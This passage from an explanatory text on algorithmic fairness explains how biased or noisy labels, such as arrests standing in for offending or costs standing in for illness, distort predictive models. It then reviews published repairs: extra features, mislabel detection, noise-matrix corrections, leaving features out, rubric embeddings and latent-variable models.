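The averages do provide indirect evidence about noise. In the reliability model, a score of 2 implied an ability of 1.6 in the group with the accurate exam and 1.0 in the group with the noisy one. Selective colleges admit mostly high scorers, so if the tests were much noisier for disadvantaged students, those students should get lower grades than others with the same score. Their similar grades suggest that the extra noise is small, unless a second error offsets it. For example, if the exam also took 1.2 points off every score in the noisier group, the two ability estimates would be equal at a score of 2 but different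 at a score of 1. Agreement across the whole range of scores would therefore be much stronger evidence than agreement at one point.

The results also apply only to students whom these colleges admitted. In The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024), Elaine Allensworth, an education researcher at the University of Chicago, raised this objection to an earlier version of the work. She had co-written a study of high-school students in general, which found that school grades predicted college graduation better than ACT scores did. Almost everyone at a highly selective college had excellent school grades, so grades there vary too little to predict much. And a college that admits a disadvantaged student with a modest score has probably seen other signs of ability, so such students may do better than the average applicant with the same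 background and score.

First-year grades are also a proxy for ability. If students from poorer families have to work during term, or come from schools that taught less of the material, their grades may understate their ability as much as their test scores do. Comparing the two measures would then not reveal the error, just as comparing two risk scores based on the same arrests would not reveal bias in the arrests. This doesn't matter to a college that only wants to predict first-year grades, but one that wants to find the most able applicants would have to compare test scores with an outcome less affected by money, or follow students long enough for their early disadvantages to fade.

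## Repairs: better measurement, better labels and statistical correction

The best repair for a bad label is to replace it with one closer to the construct, as when the health-cost researchers trained a model to predict illness instead of cost. But such a label may not exist, or may cost too much to collect for everyone. An organisation then has to collect other data or correct the data it has. Correction requires some knowledge of the errors, which has to come from outside the dataset.

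### More informative features

When the labels are right but one group's features are noisy, a college can look for additional features. Theorem 3 in Dutta and colleagues gives the exact condition under which this helps. Let X be the features the college already has, X′ a new one and Y the label. Chernoff information in group B rises if and only if, within that group,

I(X′; Y | X) > 0

This expression is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much someone who already knows X can learn about Y from X′. It is zero if X′ is a function of X, so converting exam scores into percentiles adds no information about Y.

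Dutta and colleagues return to their example in which group B's exam scores average 1 for non-graduates and 4 for graduates, with a variance of 1 in each class, so Chernoff information is 9/8. The college now adds a second test with the same variance, on which non-graduates average 1 and graduates average 2. The two scores are independent within each class, so the squared gaps between the class averages add up, and Chernoff information rises to (3² + 1²)/8 = 5/4.

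The college also wants group B's graduates to have the same chance of admission as group A's. The error exponent of the classifier that achieves this rises from 0.5 to 0.68. The college still rejects 2.3% of group B's graduates, but it now admits 12.3% of the group's non-graduates instead of 15.9%. To match group A's Chernoff information of 2, the new test would have to separate the class means by about 2.6 points, almost as much as the exam does.

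Repeating a noisy measurement also meets the condition. In the earlier example of a noisy exam, group B had a Chernoff information of 1 and a lowest possible error of 7.9%. Averaging two sittings would halve the noise variance, raise Chernoff information to 1.33 and lower the error to 5.1%. Averaging four would lower it to 3.7%, still above the 2.3% achievable with a noise-free exam.

Dutta and colleagues say that the theorem explains why *active fairness* has succeeded. This approach, associated with Noriega-Campero and colleagues, uses additional features to make decisions fairer. For example, a bank could have a person reconsider an application before the software rejects it, or a hospital could examine some patients more carefully.

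Collecting extra data takes time and effort from the people being assessed. If the college asks only group B for a second test, the group that the exam measures less accurately has to do more for the same place. Dutta and colleagues reply that people who apply for jobs or seek treatment usually want a closer look. A job applicant would rather be interviewed than rejected on the basis of a CV, and a patient in pain would rather have tests than be quickly dismissed.

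They add that an organisation can collect the new features from everyone. This shares the burden but may not narrow the gap. If the second test in their example worked equally well in both groups, Chernoff information would rise by 1/8 in each, and the difference would stay at 7/8.

### More labels and better labels

Theorem 3 assumes the labels are correct. If they are biased, collecting more of them can do harm. Li and colleagues showed this with *active learning*, in which a program chooses which examples people label next.

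Their first experiment used the Adult income data. To create a better label, they changed randomly chosen women from "low income" to "high income" until equal shares of men and women were labelled "high income". They then trained a model on the original labels, starting with ten people and adding up to 200 labels one at a time. When choosing whose label to add next, the program gave priority to people about whom the model was uncertain and whose labels were expected to narrow the gap in true positive rates.

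The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the original labels, and the gap shrank as the model received more labels. It was less accurate for women when judged by the better labels, and that gap grew. Some active-learning methods collect more examples from the group with the lower accuracy. These methods would have collected more examples from men if they had relied on the original labels.

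The second experiment used 1,471 tweets, each with about ten ratings from crowd workers. To imitate a worst case, Li and colleagues gave each tweet the label from whichever of its raters had the largest accuracy gap between African American English and other tweets. Again, the gap appeared to shrink on the observed labels but grew on the better ones. One weakness of the better labels is that they come from the collection of about 25,000 tweets in which Sap and colleagues found that raters more often called African American English offensive.

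Money for labelling may do more good if it is spent correcting wrong labels. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) presents DeCoLe, a tool that looks for labels that are probably wrong so that people can check those first. Earlier tools assumed that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, but DeCoLe lets it depend on the group as well.

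Raters are more likely to miss hate speech aimed at some groups, such as LGBTQ people. The researchers tested DeCoLe on a hate-speech dataset with ordinary labels, more careful labels and a record of which group each post was about. For every group, DeCoLe found more of the wrong labels than earlier methods did. Like the tool that searched for shrunken face masks, it probably works less well when a group's labels are all wrong in the same way.

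### Correcting for known error rates

An organisation may know how often its labels are wrong without knowing which ones. It can write each group's error rates as a *noise matrix*, with a row for each true label and a column for each recorded one. In the college's file, 30% of group B's graduates appear as failures, so the group's matrix is

| | Recorded as failure | Recorded as graduate |
|---|---|---|
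| Really failed | 1 | 0 |
| Really graduated | 0.3 | 0.7 |

*Forward correction* works like Adriaensen and colleagues' method for the student data. The model predicts the true label, and the matrix converts that prediction into a probability for the recorded label.

*Backward correction* changes the training loss instead, using the inverse of the matrix. Each recorded graduate in group B then counts as 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 graduates and −0.43 failures. The file lists 35 graduates and 65 failures. After the correction, the 35 recorded graduates count as 50 graduates and −15 failures, so the totals match the true numbers, 50 graduates and 50 failures.

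The error rate has to come from somewhere, such as a survey of former students, and a wrong rate creates a bias of its own:

| Rate of missed graduates the college assumes | Corrected number of graduates | True chance of graduating at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 41 | 61% |
| 30% (correct) | 50 | 50% |
| 50% | 70 | 36% |

In each row, the college intends to admit everyone with at least an even chance. If it assumes too low a rate, it remains too strict with group B, and if it assumes too high a rate, it becomes too lenient.

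A loss function that Wang, Liu and Levy designed for equalized odds needs slightly less information. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a group-weighted version of *peer loss*, which rewards a model for agreeing with a person's own label more often than with randomly chosen labels. If a fraction a of a group's positives and a fraction b of its negatives have wrong labels, the advantage that peer loss measures is multiplied by 1 − a − b. A weight of 1/(1 − a − b) restores it, so an analyst needs only the sum of a and b for each group.

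Zhang and colleagues wanted sufficiency on the true labels, which sufficiency on biased labels does not guarantee. Their penalty, CMI-REG, is based on the conditional mutual information between the true label Y and the group G, given the model's score S:

I(Y; G | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, G)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the score satisfies sufficiency, learning someone's group does not reduce the uncertainty about their label, so the difference is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average sufficiency gap is at most (√2/K)√I(Y; G | S), where K is the number of classes. With two classes, lowering I(Y; G | S) to 0.005 guarantees an average gap of at most 0.05.

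Nobody can calculate this quantity directly, because the true labels are missing. For each batch of training data, the program therefore does the following:

1. The main model gives everyone in the batch a score.
2. Two small helper models predict the true label, one from the score alone and the other from the score and the group. The program trains them on the recorded labels with forward correction.
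3. The program uses backward correction to estimate how well each helper predicts the true labels. If knowing the group helps, the penalty is positive.
4. The program adjusts the main model to reduce its ordinary training loss plus a multiple of the penalty.

The group is necessary only during training. Once the model is in use, it can score people without knowing their group.

Zhang and colleagues tested CMI-REG on eight datasets of tables, text and images. They added errors to four of them, and the other four, including the student data with biased grade predictions, had real errors. According to the abstract, the method narrows the sufficiency gap by "up to 7.2%" without a significant loss of overall accuracy. The figure must be in percentage points, because some gaps shrank by about half.

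The paper's main results cover the four datasets with added errors and combine the penalty with seven training losses. The gap narrowed in 21 of the 28 combinations, widened in six and stayed the same in one. A few examples show how much the results varied:

| Dataset and training loss | Gap without / with penalty | AUC without / with penalty | Gap when trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, ordinary loss | 0.029 / 0.016 | 0.899 / 0.903 | 0.013 |
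| Larger income dataset, forward correction | 0.038 / 0.019 | 0.801 / 0.802 | 0.003 |
| Bar exam, noise-tolerant loss | 0.099 / 0.050 | 0.462 / 0.257 | 0.018 |
| Larger income dataset, peer loss | 0.030 / 0.054 | 0.730 / 0.686 | 0.003 |

The largest reduction is for the bar exam, but that model ranks students worse than chance, so its small gap is not useful. The improvements in the first two rows are more convincing.

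These tests also favoured the method. The researchers gave the program the exact noise matrices and used correct labels to choose its settings. When they estimated the matrices from the recorded labels instead, the penalty still usually narrowed the gap but improved accuracy less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the matrices is impossible in general without further information or assumptions. The penalty also becomes biased if errors depend on the features, as they did when annotators misjudged students who studied little.

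### Leaving features out

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that giving a model every available feature can be harmful when the label is a proxy. Designers often do this because they expect an unhelpful feature to do little harm.

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z the feature in question and X the other features. One model predicts the proxy from X alone and the other predicts it from X and Z, where Ŷ is the second model's prediction. Averaged over X, their squared errors on the true outcome differ by

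error with Z − error without Z = Var(Ŷ | X) − 2 Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)

The variance measures how far Z moves the predictions for people who are otherwise alike, and the covariance shows whether it moves them in the right direction. If the covariance is zero or negative, adding Z cannot reduce the error. When predictions are linear in Z, this means Z should be left out if, among people with the same X, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs.

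Their example concerns arrests as a proxy for offending. Z is how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood, and every quantity has mean 0 and variance 1:

behaviour = βZ + other causes

arrests = αZ + γ × behaviour + noise

Both equations hold in each of two periods, and the other causes of behaviour have a covariance of δ between the periods. A court knows a defendant's past arrests and neighbourhood and wants to predict future behaviour.

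If two defendants have the same number of past arrests and neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. That person is also less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests gives the higher risk score to the defendant who is less likely to reoffend.

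Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β. With β = 0, their equations give these squared errors:

| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting arrests | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Error in predicting behaviour | 0.98 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood improves the predictions of arrests but makes the predictions of behaviour less accurate than predicting the average for everyone, which would give an error of 1.

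The rule about signs is cautious because, with these settings, the correlations have opposite signs only when β is below about 0.09, but leaving out the neighbourhood improves predictions of behaviour until β reaches about 0.38. Between those values, among people with the same record, those in more heavily policed neighbourhoods offend somewhat more, but the model greatly overestimates the difference.

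We cannot tell from arrest data which case applies. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county to train models on real rearrests, with age and past arrests as inputs. One model also had an indicator for areas with many arrests. Since nobody knows who reoffended, the researchers simulated reoffending under different assumptions about the effect of the area. Adding the indicator made the model worse if people arrested in these areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to.

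Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic copy of the hospital data, which recorded chronic diseases as well as costs, to train two models to predict future cost. One model used 150 inputs and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race. The smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

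Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, extra features cannot make predictions worse if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by noise unrelated to the features. The advice to leave features out applies to labels with systematic errors, so it is not a reason to exclude race from the cancer model. When better labels are too expensive to collect for the full dataset, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting them for a small sample and using that sample to decide which features to keep.

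### Letting experts choose the features

The rule about signs applies to one feature at a time, which makes it impractical for essays and letters. Designers often represent a document as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers produced by a language model. No single number has a clear meaning, so a designer can't go through the list and remove the unsuitable ones.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied label bias using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and then added bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each, with b between 0 and 2.5.

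They trained models on the biased scores and admitted the top 20%. To measure bias, they changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and compared the model's scores for the male and female versions. For an ordinary embedding, theory gives

bias = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The first number is the bias without any added error, and it slightly favours women. The last number measures how much the wording changes affect the apparent gender of the applicant. At b = 2.5, the male version of an application scores about 3.9 points higher than the female version, and the model admits almost no women.

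Removing the signs of gender helped only partly. A model could still predict applicants' gender from the edited text with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.996 before editing. Averaging the scores of the male and female versions removed the measured bias but left women with lower scores than they deserved. The ordinary embedding had missed some information about past academic performance, and signs of gender had partly made up for it until averaging removed their effect.

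Isley and colleagues instead worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant measures: 335 for academic record, 39 for letters of recommendation, 14 for essays and 8 for work history. A language model scored every application on each measure, and a regression used these *rubric embeddings* to predict the biased scores. The regression showed almost no bias when the researchers swapped the signs of gender. At every level of added bias, it admitted more women than the other methods tested, and the students it admitted had the highest average original score.

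A model with both the rubric and the ordinary embedding predicted the biased scores more accurately but the original scores less accurately. Once the rubric captures what the officers look for, the ordinary embedding adds little information about merit but a good deal about gender, and therefore about the added bias. This is the condition in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem, with a covariance close to zero.

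The test conditions favor the method. The "true" scores came from officers who apply much the same criteria as the rubric, so the test would not reveal a fault in those criteria. The added bias also depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues warn that biased labels can distort the weights on legitimate criteria. For example, if women do more public service and past officers undervalued women, the regression may give public service too little weight. A rubric also takes a lot of staff time to develop, and leaving out group membership prevents uses of it that may be justified, as in some medical predictions.

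### Modelling the construct

Statisticians can also model the construct itself as a *latent variable*, an unrecorded quantity that helps to explain the recorded ones. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses this approach. In a Bayesian model, the analyst states in advance which values of each unknown are plausible and then updates these *priors* with data.

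They returned to the policing example and treated behaviour as the latent variable. Their model predicted behaviour more accurately than either of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' models at every value of β, and almost as well as a regression trained on behaviour itself. Its errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood, unlike those of the other two models.

The success relied on strong priors. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that arrests differ between neighbourhoods by α + βγ. We can estimate this total from arrest data, but not how much of it comes from policing and how much from behaviour. For example, if γ = 0.4, the total is 0.4 both when α = 0.4 and β = 0 and when α = 0.32 and β = 0.2. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore centred their priors for β and γ on the true values, which they knew because they had created the data. When they used a wrong value for either, accuracy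 fell, and a wrong β also made the errors depend on neighbourhood again. They consider it impossible to know enough about real crime data to set such priors, and recommend trying a range of values to see how much the predictions change.

Their second, more realistic example uses an American health survey that asks people whether a doctor has diagnosed them with diabetes and also tests their blood. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Mikhaeil and colleagues built a model in which a person has diabetes if a latent severity passes one threshold, and has a diagnosis only if it passes a higher one. They used these percentages to set the diagnosis thresholds for insured and uninsured people.

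Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes. When insurance status was an input, they underestimated it more for uninsured people. The latent-variable model's predictions closely matched the risk shown by the blood tests in both groups, and it did about as well overall as a model trained on the blood tests.

Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 85.8% to 86.2%, but accuracy is not very informative here. About 14% of people have diabetes, so predicting that nobody has it would be right about 86% of the time. The better-calibrated risks matter more for deciding whom to test. The published error rates covered the same country and nearly the same years as the survey, a better match than most analysts can expect.

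Another approach uses several proxies for the same construct. A *structural equation model* treats each proxy as a mixture of the construct and error:

proxy = τ + λ × construct + error

The *loading* λ shows how strongly the proxy reflects the construct. The model estimates the loadings from how the proxies vary together, then combines the proxies into a score that gives less weight to weak ones. In *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, Kraus and Kern compared using one such model for everyone with using a separate one for each group. Separate models can allow for a proxy that is weaker in one group, but in this set-up they also erase any difference between the groups' average scores.

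In simulations with health costs, a single model gave better-calibrated predictions than separate models for the cost inputs. As the groups' costs grew further apart, the separate models led to larger errors, especially for the smaller group. But the simulated proxies worked equally well in both groups, and the difference in costs was real. The simulations therefore show that erasing a real difference does harm, but they don't show which approach is better when measurement differs between groups.

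Kraus and Kern also applied a single model to the hospital data from the health-cost study. They combined six measures (number of chronic diseases, cholesterol, blood sugar, kidney function, blood pressure and anaemia) into a latent health score and trained a model to predict it. Black and white patients with the same predicted risk were about equally ill on three of the six measures, but Black patients still had higher blood sugar and blood pressure, and white patients scored higher on the anaemia measure. Using a single model or separate ones for the cost inputs made almost no difference here.

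Combining proxies works best when their errors are unrelated. If a group sees doctors less often, most of its health records may understate illness, and a structural equation model would treat that shared error as part of the construct.

The table sets out what each repair requires, the best evidence that it helps and its main weakness.

| Repair | Required knowledge | Tested gain | Main failure |
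|---|---|---|---|
| More informative features | Which new features add information about a correct label | In Dutta and colleagues' example, wrongly admitted non-graduates fall from 15.9% to 12.3% | The group with worse data bears the burden, or everyone does and the gap remains |
| Finding and correcting wrong labels | Group membership, and people who can label accurately | DeCoLe found more wrong hate-speech labels than earlier tools | Probably misses errors that affect a whole group in the same way |
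| Correction for error rates | How often each group's labels are wrong | CMI-REG narrowed the sufficiency gap in 21 of 28 combinations | Wrong rates, or errors that depend on the features |
| Leaving out a feature | How the feature is related to the true outcome | More high-need patients selected at every programme size | The relation is usually impossible to check |
| Rubric embeddings | Which criteria should count | More women and higher original scores among those admitted | Biased labels can still distort the weights |
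| Latent variables | How the construct produces the recorded data | Diabetes predictions about as good as with true labels | Wrong assumptions can bring the bias back |
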